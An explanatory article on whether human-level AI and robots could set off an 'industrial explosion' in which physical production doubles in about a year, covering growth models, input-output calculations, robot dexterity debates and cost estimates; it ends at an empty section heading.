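# Industrial Explosion: Could Human-Level AI and Robots Make Industry Double in a Year?

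## What is an industrial explosion, and what would make one possible?

An industrial explosion is a period in which automated factories, directed by artificial intelligence, build more factories and robots so quickly that physical production doubles in about a year or less. No economy has ever grown this fast; physical output now takes a few decades to double. People who study advanced AI care about this because military strength and material comfort depend on how much a country can build, and because compounding growth turns a small head start into a large lead. If two countries started with equal output and each doubled it every year, but one began two years earlier, that country would have four times the output of the other.

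A company can order more lathes, trucks and generators, but nobody can manufacture more workers. Damon Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this has always limited physical production. Extra factories would achieve little today because there would be nobody to staff them or use the tools they made. If machines could do all the work, including making and repairing machines, factories could produce workers too. Industry could then keep using its output to expand its capacity for as long as energy and materials held out.

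The argument needs only human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the mental work of a competent person at a competitive cost, but no better. Binder assumes no other new technology and no AI that improves itself to superhuman ability. That makes the claim easier to check than most claims about the future of AI, because it concerns kinds of factory and machine that already exist. These assumptions leave open how fast automated industry could grow once it is running and, separately, how long the first robots and automated factories would take to build. Whatever the answers, governments might forbid such growth, or people might not want it.

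### A growth rate from three numbers

Physical capital is the stock of things that producers use to make other things: factories, machines, power plants, vehicles, robots and computers. The capital-output ratio is the value of that stock divided by the value of what it produces in a year. Depreciation is the share of the stock that wears out or falls out of use each year. In US government accounts, equipment typically depreciates at 10 to 20 percent a year and structures at 2 to 4 percent, according to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026). A simple model of growth needs these quantities and one more, the share of output that people reinvest instead of consuming:

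growth rate = (share of output reinvested ÷ capital-output ratio) − depreciation rate

The first term is the new capital the economy adds each year, as a fraction of its existing capital. The second subtracts the fraction it must replace each year to keep its capital stock constant. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous growth rate, so growth of 0.02 a year means doubling in about 35 years, and growth of 0.69 a year means doubling in about one.

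Economists call this the Harrod–Domar model. Evsey Domar published his version in 1946 with the Great Depression in mind, when so many people were out of work that there was someone to run any new machine. Output then depended on capital alone. Labour is scarce in ordinary times, and economists largely moved on to models that reflect this. Full automation would again make output depend on capital alone.

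An imaginary country has a million workers, $200 billion of capital and $100 billion of output a year. Its capital-output ratio is 2, close to the figure for US manufacturing that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Depreciation is 8 percent a year. People consume four-fifths of output, roughly the share Binder reports for today's economy, and invest the rest. Growth is 0.20 ÷ 2 − 0.08, or 2 percent a year, and the country can sustain it only if its workforce grows or its technology improves at a matching pace.

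Suppose the country now reinvests everything but its workforce stays fixed. It will grow much more slowly than the 42 percent a year the equation gives. In the first year it adds $84 billion of capital, enough to equip 420,000 new workers, but only the existing workers are there to use it. Giving them more machines each raises output a little. A common textbook assumption is that output rises with the cube root of capital when labour is fixed, so 42 percent more capital yields 12 percent more output. The gain shrinks every year while the cost of replacing worn-out equipment rises. Growth stops when replacement takes all of output, which happens when output reaches two and a half times its starting level.

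If machines fill the jobs instead, and the robots and computers to replace each worker cost $20,000, the country's capital rises to $220 billion and its capital-output ratio to 2.2. With all output reinvested, the growth rate is 1 ÷ 2.2 − 0.08, or about 37 percent a year, and output doubles in a little under two years. It can keep doubling without running short of workers because each new factory comes with its own machine workforce. If people consumed half of output, doubling would take nearly five years. If they still consumed four-fifths, the country would grow by about 1 percent a year, slower than before. Automation alone therefore does very little in this model. It matters because it makes heavy reinvestment worthwhile, which Binder also sees as the main difference between an automated economy and the present one.

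The equation makes two crude assumptions that affect any real estimate. It treats all output as interchangeable, but a country that mostly produces services such as haircuts would have to switch to making things like lathes before it could reinvest most of its output. It also assumes that new capital is productive immediately, although factories take time to build. Binder's more detailed calculations account for both problems and still give a doubling time of about a year for an economy that reinvests everything.

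Technology stands still in all of this. In practice things get cheaper as people make more of them, often along an experience curve, in which unit cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

unit cost = starting cost × (cumulative production ÷ starting cumulative production)^(−b)

The exponent b measures how quickly producers learn, and each doubling multiplies cost by 2^(−b). Davidson and Hadshar's figure for the whole economy is that cost halves after three doublings, which would make b one-third and cut cost by about 21 percent with each doubling. Their figures for particular industries range from one doubling to ten, and they found no trustworthy data for robots. Cheaper machines lower the capital-output ratio, which raises the growth rate. In the invented country, halving the cost of all capital would shorten the doubling time to ten months.

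### Industries copy themselves, robots need not

The self-replicating machines that Davidson and Hadshar describe are a large set of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Together, the factories can produce everything in the set. Davidson and Hadshar think an individual robot probably won't be able to build another robot, and their argument doesn't require it. Most of the equipment would not look like a person. World industry already works this way. Every machine in it was made in a factory, and the workforce is the only essential input that factories do not make.

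Engineers call a system's ability to make everything it needs "closure". NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, divides closure into matter, energy and information. The system must be able to make every part, power every process and direct all of it. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space estimated that 90 to 96 percent closure was achievable. The rest, which engineers nicknamed "vitamin parts", would be light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, and would have to be shipped from Earth.

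An automated industry on Earth would have an easier start, because it could buy the parts it couldn't make itself from ordinary factories. But if it made 96 percent of its own inputs, it could expand quickly only until it was using all the outside supply of the other 4 percent. After that, it could grow only as fast as that supply grew, unless it learned to make the parts or do without them.

### Where the idea came from

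The mathematics is older than the computer. John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, a paper he first read at Princeton in 1932, asked how fast an economy could expand if its goods were all produced from one another. He described the economy as a list of processes. Process i uses up an amount a_ij of each good j and yields an amount b_ij one period later, and x_i is the intensity at which the economy runs that process. For a given set of intensities, compare the total output of each good with the total input of it. The good with the lowest ratio sets the pace, since the others cannot keep growing without it. The fastest possible expansion comes from choosing the intensities that make this lowest ratio as high as it can be:

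α = max over x of [ min over j of ( Σ b_ij x_i ÷ Σ a_ij x_i ) ]

Here α is the factor by which everything grows in one period, so an α of 2 means annual doubling if the period is a year. Von Neumann proved that the technically possible processes determine a single value of α. His proof assumed constant returns to scale, the reinvestment of all income beyond the necessities of life, and natural resources and labour that could expand without limit. The assumption about labour was unrealistic in 1932, but fully capable robots would come close to making it true, although supplies of ores and fuels would still be limited.

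In 1979 a NASA workshop compared two ways of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon from 100 tons of delivered machinery. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a plant that made only solar cells would take 6,000 years, while one that also made copies of itself would take under 20. The leaders of the following year's summer study planned to avoid self-replication because they thought it too controversial. Robert Frosch, who ran NASA, came in the third week and insisted that they include it, and four participants left to form their own team on the topic.

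That team sketched a plan, which NASA did not fund, for a 100-ton "seed" factory that would mine lunar soil, smelt it, cast and machine parts, assemble them and roof itself with solar panels. In NASA's tables, a one-year replication time gives an output after ten working years of 51,200 tons a year if each unit builds only its own copy, and over 1.2 million if all units pool their work so that each new piece of equipment starts helping immediately. The gap shows how sensitive compounding is to delay. The study is weak evidence about speed, because the team picked the one-year replication time as a reasonable working value and then checked that rough estimates of mass and power were consistent with it.

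Economists took up the question separately. Robin Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* added machine workers to a standard growth model. With settings he considered conservative, output grew by 4.3 percent a year without machine intelligence and by 45 percent with it, enough to double in about 18 months. His model has no depreciation, puts new capital to work immediately, and gets much of its fast growth from computer prices that halve every two years, so its agreement with later estimates is partly luck.

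Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, discussed this kind of very rapid growth in interviews in 2023, and Davidson and Hadshar treated it briefly but systematically in May 2025, in what they called a rough research note. Binder's 2026 series and article examine the data in the most detail. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* applies von Neumann's method to input-output tables, the government accounts of what every industry buys from every other. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* examines how long today's economy would take to change over, given that it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and raw metal. The literature is still small. The notes to Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, estimate that the subject gets about 1 percent of the attention given to the intelligence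 explosion.

### How it differs from an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the older idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. It is a rapid rise in the abilities of AI that begins once AI systems can design better AI systems. An intelligence explosion increases the quality and quantity of machine thinking, whereas an industrial explosion increases the quantity of physical things. The two overlap in the production of computer chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes between improving AI software, improving chip designs and building more chip factories, the last of which is also industrial growth.

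Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later because physical tasks are more varied than AI research, records of how people do them are scarcer and more expensive to gather, and physical work involves practical obstacles that software doesn't face. They also expect it to be slower at first, since a company can run millions of copies of a capable AI system as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to make millions of humanoid robots after perfecting the design. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robots every one to four years.

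The point about copying seems solid, since software can be copied as a file, while a machine has to be built. The point about a later start is more open to dispute. Binder argues that an AI able to do every job people now do remotely could also operate a robot, in which case most of the delay would come from building the machines.

Industrial growth can be more dependable than AI research progress, even if it is slower, because doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, resources permitting, while doubling research effort may not double progress. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives rough estimates of the chance that AI progress would speed up over time, leaving aside regulation and conflict: about 50 percent if AI improves only its own software, and about 80 percent if it expands chip production. An industrial explosion does not require an intelligence explosion,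 since the argument about workers holds even if AI never becomes more capable than a competent person.

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers and make them more productive. This brings a one-time gain, because people can only work so efficiently and their number stays about the same. In the second, robots and other machines under AI control replace human physical labour, and factories can build more factories without people. Compounding growth begins at this stage, because factories now produce the workforce too. In the third, which they call nanotechnology, very small machines assemble a wide range of structures and copy themselves much faster than large machines can.

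## Would AI as capable as a person also provide cheap physical labour?

AI has advanced fastest at work that people do on computers, but an industrial explosion also needs machines that can do the physical work of factories, mines and building sites. Binder expects AI that can do the computer work to lead to machines that can do the physical work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the journalist Timothy B. Lee think physical skill is a separate problem that will take much longer to solve.

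### Control as the missing part

Remote jobs require more physical understanding than people tend to assume. An animator has to know how bodies move, and a mechanical engineer has to predict how parts will behave. An AI that could do every remote job would need real-time control, spatial reasoning and the ability to keep learning. Binder argues that an AI with those skills could also run machinery.

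Suitable machinery has existed for decades. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. In the 1980s, General Motors tried to run a plant in Saginaw, Michigan, without people. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* (2026), the robots couldn't tell car models apart or fit bumpers properly, and GM eventually shut the plant.

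The other way to control a machine was to have a person do it from a distance. People began handling radioactive material with remote manipulators in the late 1940s, and later used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. This was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, because the operator still had to be paid, but it could be worthwhile almost anywhere if AI controlled the machines.

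Binder also thinks hands matter less than they seem to. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Factories could also adapt their tools, for example by mounting a drill on a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't need to grip it.

This argument is very strong for jobs that people already do through machines. Driving a remote-controlled excavator is a remote job, so an AI that can do every remote job can drive one by definition. The definition doesn't cover work that people can do with their own hands but not through a machine, and the amount of such work depends on how good robot hands and sensors are.

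### Touch and durability

Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that the data needed to teach machines manual skill doesn't exist. He has founded several robot companies, including the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his current one sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money. He points out that engineers already had good ways to record and prepare sound and images when machine learning transformed speech recognition and image labelling. For example, speech systems rely on processing that telephone engineers developed to compress voices while keeping them intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

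Companies have tried to train robots without touch data. Figure, a California robot maker, set out in *Project Go-Big* to train its humanoids on a huge collection of first-person video of people in their homes, but video doesn't show how hard hands press. In the other common method, a person steers a robot through a short task hundreds of times while a system learns to copy the motions, so the robot is limited by what the operator can feel and do. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson notes that these operators get no standard force feedback at the wrist and can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them.

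A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots will need better touch sensing than any laboratory has built. The woman did light the match, though she had large advantages over a robot because she could still feel forces through her muscles and had a lifetime of practice. The result still suggests that poor touch may make many tasks slow rather than impossible. Slow work can be enough, because a machine that worked at a quarter of human speed around the clock would do about as much in a year as a person working 2,000 hours.

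Brooks's hardware objection is harder to answer. He says nobody has made jointed robot fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry, which still relies on two-jawed grippers and suction cups. He predicted that it would take more than ten years for humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be used profitably. Six months earlier, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had called it "a few-years-away problem", Scientific American reported.

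Lee and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, discuss the same dispute in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* They ask whether bad bodies or bad brains keep today's humanoids from being very useful. Cotra leans towards brains. Lee worries about hands and reliability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. When Lee saw Starship's sidewalk delivery robots on a university campus, they seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but that still hadn't happened. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin margins held the robots back.

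Lee's other doubt is about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies would train AI on this knowledge because it would be profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

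The two sides disagree less about hands than they seem to. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs. Binder makes much the same point about tools. Brooks's argument about data is also weaker against Binder than against the robot companies, because an AI that learned a job by trying it, as a person does, would need far fewer recordings. It would still need fingers and motors that last. Human-level AI could help design better ones, but engineers would have to build them and run them for a long time to find out how they fail.

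### Robots at work in 2026

Chinese clothing factories are testing robots on picking up one piece of soft fabric at a time, which is hard for machines. According to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the robots' maker, Aitu, reports a 97 percent success rate for one product category and one type of fabric. But the robots are slow. In 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report on humanoids in factories, Aitu's chief executive put their efficiency at 20 to 30 percent of a human worker's. At an exhibition, a prototype took ten seconds just to bring a piece of cloth to the table. At one piece every ten seconds, a 97 percent success rate means a failure about every six minutes. The robot's hand is shaped like a clip, and the robot needs different hands for different steps. This fits both Binder's claim that simple grippers can do a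 lot and Brooks's claim that human-like fingers aren't ready for factories.

Robots do better with rigid objects. Xinhua reports that the G2, made by PIABOT Robotics, completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds. On a line making seat-belt parts, it cut the time to tap holes from about 18 seconds for a worker to as little as 12.9. Machines have long outpaced people at single repetitive tasks, but to replace workers in general, robots would have to switch between tasks without much new engineering. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says that robots cannot yet run a whole production flow without people, and that getting them to handle unfamiliar materials is still a key technical problem. He expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 proving robots in individual processes, and to begin scaling up coordinated work across several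 tasks between 2028 and 2030.

Figure's latest test measured flexibility more directly, by having humanoids tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. In September 2026, Figure reported that the robots had finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials. A model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour managed 9 percent, according to Salvador (2026) in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Because the difference came from the training data, the result supports Cotra's view that brains are the main limit, at least for these chores. It is weaker evidence about dexterity. Holson estimates that current methods place a robot's hands to within one to three centimetres, which is accurate enough for folding laundry but not for most assembly. Figure has also moved closer to Brooks's position on touch. Its control model now takes input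 from fingertip touch sensors and cameras in the palms, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

A robot with a high success rate may still depend on a lot of human help. Manufacturers refused all of the 潮新闻 reporter's repeated requests to see humanoids at work, most often because the robots had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, says that three separate groups of people support Waymo's driverless taxis, including remote staff who can send a car instructions when it can't handle a situation and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. By his count, a food delivery robot needs at least three people for each trip: one to load it, one to unload it and a remote operator in case of trouble. He still expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030, and hopes for 2040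 at the latest.

Most humanoids have not gone into factories. Makers shipped over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, and theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth, according to Counterpoint Research figures on the trade site HumanoidMegaHub. BMW has been testing humanoids at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, but The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports that experts warn the efficiency gains may fall short of the claims. Hyundai does not plan to deploy its Atlas humanoids in its own factories until 2028, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026).

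Conventional factory automation has a longer record. The Economist reports that a Siemens factory in Amberg, Germany, makes about 20 times as much as it did in 1989 with roughly the same number of workers. Lee expects more automation of this kind, with specialised machines doing nearly all of a job and a person doing the rest. The tasks left to people could still limit growth.

None of these robots was controlled by human-level AI, so their failures cannot refute a claim about what such AI could do. But they do show that robots would start with limited ability in general manual work if human-level AI arrived soon. Binder's case is convincing for vehicles, cranes, excavators and the many factory jobs that simple grippers can handle, but for fine assembly and repair it depends on unfinished engineering.

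### What a robot worker would cost

The payback time is how long a robot takes to do work worth its purchase price:

payback time = robot price ÷ (hourly wage × hours worked per year × speed relative to a person)

In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works all 8,760 hours of the year, as fast as a person who costs $30 an hour. It does $262,800 worth of work and pays for itself in about six weeks. This leaves out repairs and charging time, but it also leaves out some costs of employing people, such as benefits and breaks, which would shorten the payback time.

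Full-size humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because companies make few of them and do a lot of custom engineering, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. Binder finds a mass-production cost below $100,000 plausible, since the parts resemble those of a car. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is aiming for $20,000 or less for its full-size Optimus. Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), expects a smaller fall in price, perhaps fourfold at most, because machines that move real loads cannot keep shrinking as computer chips did. A fourfold drop would still bring the price of a $200,000 robot down to $50,000.

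Less favourable assumptions make the payback time much longer. A $100,000 robot that works half the hours at half human speed does $65,700 worth of work a year, so it takes about 18 months to pay for itself. Aitu also estimates about 18 months for its own robot, though with different wages and prices. Many factory owners would accept that, provided the robot lasted much longer than 18 months and needed little attention. The robot does $15 worth of work per hour of running, so a supervisor on $30 an hour who could watch only two robots would cost as much as their work was worth. With ten robots per supervisor, the payback time would be 23 months.

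Every robot also needs a computer to control it, and here the uncertainty is much larger. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that 1 petaFLOP per second, or a million billion arithmetic operations a second, is probably enough to match the human brain. The plausible range runs from about a hundredth of that figure to a hundred times it. A server that delivers 30 petaFLOP per second costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, so at the central estimate the computing for a robot that never stops costs about $14,000. Two robots that each work half the time can share a computer, which halves the cost per robot.

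| Robot | Payback without computing | With computing, central estimate | With computing, top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000, all hours, human speed | 6 weeks | 9 weeks | 5.5 years |
| $100,000, half the hours, half speed | 18 months | 20 months | 12 years |

At the bottom of the range, computing would cost about $140 per robot and make almost no difference. At the top, it would cost far more than the robot's body, and the slower robot would probably wear out before it had paid for itself. Carlsmith estimated the computing needed to match a brain, and a particular AI program may need more or less than that. Binder treats the central figure as a loose upper bound, since AI already does many tasks with less computing, and the cost of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly.

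Expensive labour would slow growth less than these payback times might suggest, because robots and computers would be a small part of an automated economy's capital. In Binder's model, making both ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 if plants keep their current hours. The $100,000 robot is a somewhat harsher case, because its purchase price per hour of human-equivalent work is 13 times as high. A hundredfold rise in computing costs would be well beyond what he tested. Unless costs rise that much, whether robots can do the work matters more than their price.

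### People working under AI direction

AI could also raise physical output before robots are ready, in the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages. Manual workers would wear cameras and microphones, perhaps just their phones, and AI would watch them work and advise them in real time. It would also redesign processes and coordinate large projects. Forethought's paper estimates the total gain by multiplying three factors:

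2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to about 10

The first factor comes from studies of mostly manual jobs, in which the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second comes from differences between firms, where a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. The third assumes that office workers displaced by AI would move into manual work.

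Multiplying the factors makes sense only if they are independent, and the first two probably overlap. Well-run firms are productive partly because they hire good workers and train them well, so some of the same gain appears in both factors. Some of the gap between firms also comes from better equipment, which advice can't supply. Davidson and Hadshar roughly correct for this by using two standard deviations above the mean for firms, instead of the three they use for workers.

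A shortage of machines limits the third factor. Under a textbook rule, output rises with the cube root of capital and the two-thirds power of labour. With the same machines, doubling both the number of workers and their individual productivity would therefore multiply output by about 2.5 instead of four. If better organisation triples that, the total gain is about 7.5 times, or a little over 4 times using the low end of the range for firms. The gain may be larger in factories that stand idle at night, since a second shift could use the same machines, but faster workers would add very little at a smelter or power station already running at capacity.

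Davidson and Hadshar cite no trials of AI guidance for manual workers. They give figures for the gaps between existing workers and firms, and assume that instruction could close them. It probably could where the average worker lacks information, such as the right machine setting or the best order for a set of repairs. It would do less where the best workers are stronger, or have practised a movement for years. A factor of 10 is therefore a guess at what might be possible, and a gain of two to four times seems easier to defend until someone runs the trials.

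Another limit is whether people would be willing to take direction from AI. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively, but he doubts that people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't. A milder version, in which workers choose to take AI's advice because it makes their jobs easier or better paid, needs no hardware beyond a phone. Factories could use it to build the first large batches of robots.

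## How fast could fully automated industry double with today's methods?

Davidson and Hadshar made two quick estimates of how fast fully automated industry could grow, and Binder made a much more detailed one. All three put the doubling time at roughly one to two years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar took one of their methods from Binder and a colleague, and that method uses some of the same government data as Binder's detailed estimate.

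### What US factories produce and what they are worth

One quick estimate compares the yearly value added of US manufacturing with the value of its capital. Value added is the price of an industry's output minus what it buys from other industries. Forethought's paper gives manufacturing $2.6bn of value added in 2022 and $5.4bn of physical capital, but both figures should be in trillions. Value added is $2.668 trillion in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Capital is $5.464 trillion in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes the official capital accounts.

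At that pace, manufacturing takes about two years to produce as much as its capital is worth, which is how Davidson and Hadshar reach a doubling time of two years. Output would double sooner if each new machine went straight to work and helped to make the next one:

growth rate = 2,668 ÷ 5,464 = 0.49 a year

doubling time = 0.693 ÷ 0.49 = 1.4 years

This is before depreciation. If 8 percent of the capital wore out each year, doubling would take 1.7 years.

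The $5,464 billion includes intellectual property such as software and research, which made up 15.1 percent of US business capital in 2024, according to Poleg's *What American Business Capital Is Made Of*. The share may be higher in manufacturing, where chemical companies, including drug makers, hold $1,488 billion of the total, more than the makers of machinery, metals and motor vehicles combined. A new factory can reuse an old factory's designs, so this part of the capital doesn't need to be produced again. Removing 15 percent would cut the 1.4 years to 1.2.

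Wages matter more, because manufacturers paid $1,024 billion in wages and salaries in 2022, according to FRED's *Wages and salaries*, and can't reinvest that money while they need people. If machine workers cost as much as human ones, only $1,644 billion would be left to reinvest, and doubling would take 2.3 years before depreciation. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to be cheaper than people, and think that running factories day and night would more than cover the cost. They also suggest that better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to a year or less. The official data don't support that last step, which relies on the same guesses about closing the gaps between average and excellent firms as their estimate of a tenfold gain for human workers.

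The ratio also leaves out assets that factories depend on but don't own, such as mines and power stations. Value added subtracts the price of this year's ore and electricity. But twice as many factories would need twice as much of both, and the $5,464 billion doesn't include the cost of the extra mines and power stations.

### Why a robot's payback time is not a doubling time

The other quick estimate starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour, so it would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

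They don't accept five months as a doubling time, because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, the industry would need a second factory within the year, and one year's robots would have to pay for all of it instead of a tenth. In general, the factory's share of the price rises by a factor of ten years divided by the doubling time. With T for the doubling time in years and c for the share of the original price that pays for factory capital, the correction amounts to this:

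$240,000 × T = $100,000 × (1 − c + c × 10 ÷ T)

The left side is the value of the work a robot does in one doubling time. The right side is the cost of a new robot, including its full share of a new factory. Davidson and Hadshar judge that the two sides roughly balance at two years. That is right if the whole price goes to factory capital, which gives a T of 2.04 years, but T is 1.2 years if only a quarter of it does.

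Building faster also costs more. Factories usually take one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would require builders to finish them in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore settle on a doubling time of one to two years. They then cut this to about a year or less, assuming that AI would take over human mental work that might account for half the cost of making a robot.

A deeper problem is that the payback calculation uses today's wage. Employers pay $40,000 for a manual worker because workers are scarce relative to the machines and buildings they can use. If robots doubled every five months while factories doubled every two years, there would soon be more robots than equipment for them to use, and an extra robot would add very little output. The payback time measures how profitable the first robots would be, which helps predict investment, but not how fast the whole system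 would grow.

Davidson and Hadshar give this estimate less weight than the manufacturing ratio. As a check, they note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, although the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Those products grew quickly inside a much larger economy that already had the workers, metal and power they needed, so doubling all of industry is harder. The paper's answer is also uncertain, since the main text puts the initial doubling time at around a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years".

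### Accounting for everything a factory needs

Binder's method includes the mines, power stations and machinery makers that the quick estimates leave out. It uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the tables from the answers. In 1945, according to Binder, Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The steel forecast is encouraging, but it tested only the inputs that industries use up, and growth also depends on the equipment they own.

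The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses tables for 2017, with 398 types of goods and services. For each industry j and each good i, the calculation needs three numbers:

- A_ij is the value of good i that the industry uses up to make a dollar of output, such as the steel that goes into a car.
- K_ij is the value of good i that it must own to make a dollar of output a year, such as the presses in a car plant.
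- D_ij is the value of good i that it must buy each year to replace what wears out, again per dollar of output.

If x_i is the yearly output of good i and g is the growth rate, the output of every good has to equal its total use:

x_i = Σ A_ij x_j + Σ D_ij x_j + g Σ K_ij x_j

This is the material balance, and its last term is needed because an economy growing at 50 percent a year has to add half of its existing capital every year. The full equation also includes household consumption and exports, which Binder sets to zero to find the maximum.

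The unknowns are the growth rate, g, and the mix of industries, x. In matrix form, the balance is (I − A − D)x = gKx, where I is the identity matrix. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. The eigenvector x is a mix of outputs that keeps the same proportions as it grows, and the eigenvalue g is its growth rate. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one growth rate goes with a mix in which every output is positive. That rate is the maximum growth rate that von Neumann described.

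### An economy with two industries

An imaginary economy makes only machines and materials. Making a dollar's worth of machines uses up 40 cents' worth of materials, and making a dollar's worth of materials uses up 20 cents' worth of materials. The only capital is machines. Machine makers need 80 cents' worth of machines for each dollar of yearly output, and materials plants need $1.60 worth. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

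Let m be the output of machines and r the output of materials. The balance for materials is r = 0.4m + 0.2r, so r is half of m. Machine makers then need 0.8m of capital and materials plants need 1.6 × 0.5m, which is another 0.8m, for a total of 1.6m. New machines have to cover both wear and growth:

m = (0.1 + g) × 1.6m

g = 1 ÷ 1.6 − 0.1 = 0.525 a year

Output doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.525 years, or about 1.3 years. With $100 of machines a year, the accounts are:

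| | Machine makers | Materials plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | $100 | $50 | $150 |
| Materials used up | $40 | $10 | $50 |
| Machines owned | $80 | $80 | $160 |
| Machines worn out in a year | $8 | $8 | $16 |

The two industries use up all $50 of materials. Of the $100 of new machines, $16 worth replace old ones and $84 worth add to the stock of $160, so the growth rate is again 0.525.

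No other mix of materials plants and machine makers grows faster. With 20 percent more materials plants for the same output of machines, the growth rate falls to 0.47 and unused materials pile up, while with fewer plants the machine makers run short of materials.

The example also shows that an estimate can overstate growth if it covers only part of the supply chain. The machine makers have $60 of value added and $80 of capital. On their own, they seem able to grow at 0.65 a year and double in 13 months. Doubling actually takes 16 months because the materials plants have to grow too, and they need twice as much capital per dollar of output as the machine makers. The estimate for US manufacturing has the same flaw because it omits mines and power stations.

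The calculation counts robots as additional machines. If each dollar of yearly output also required 3 cents' worth of robots, growth would slow only from 0.525 to 0.51 a year. If the robots cost ten times as much, growth would slow to 0.39. Running machines for longer has a much larger effect. If both industries ran their machines for twice as many hours, each dollar of output would need half as much capital, and growth would rise to 1.15 a year.

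### Filling in the real tables

The BEA publishes the value of equipment and structures for about 70 broad industries. Binder gives each of his 398 industries the capital-output ratio of the broad industry it belongs to. Other BEA data divide the capital into about 60 kinds of asset, such as metalworking machinery or warehouses, and he matches each kind to the industry that makes it. His capital figures leave out intellectual property, which the manufacturing ratio includes.

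Because private companies also rely on public infrastructure, Binder adds $4.9 trillion of highways, $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems and $0.7 trillion of publicly owned electric utilities, which brings the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He applies separate depreciation rates to each industry's equipment and structures.

To replace workers, Binder adds two industries, robots and computing. A $30,000 robot running around the clock works as many hours as about four people, who together would cost some $280,000 a year, so replacing a dollar of physical labour a year takes about 10 cents' worth of robot. Replacing a dollar of labour of any kind also takes about 5 cents' worth of data centre. Companies own their robots but rent their computing. Binder assumes that robot makers buy a mix of what makers of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment buy, and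 need the same kind of plant as carmakers.

The robot figure is too favourable for a factory that closes at night. Unless the robot was also used elsewhere, it couldn't do four people's work, and each hour of its labour would cost about four times as much. That is still well below the tenfold increase that Binder tests.

### The growth rates

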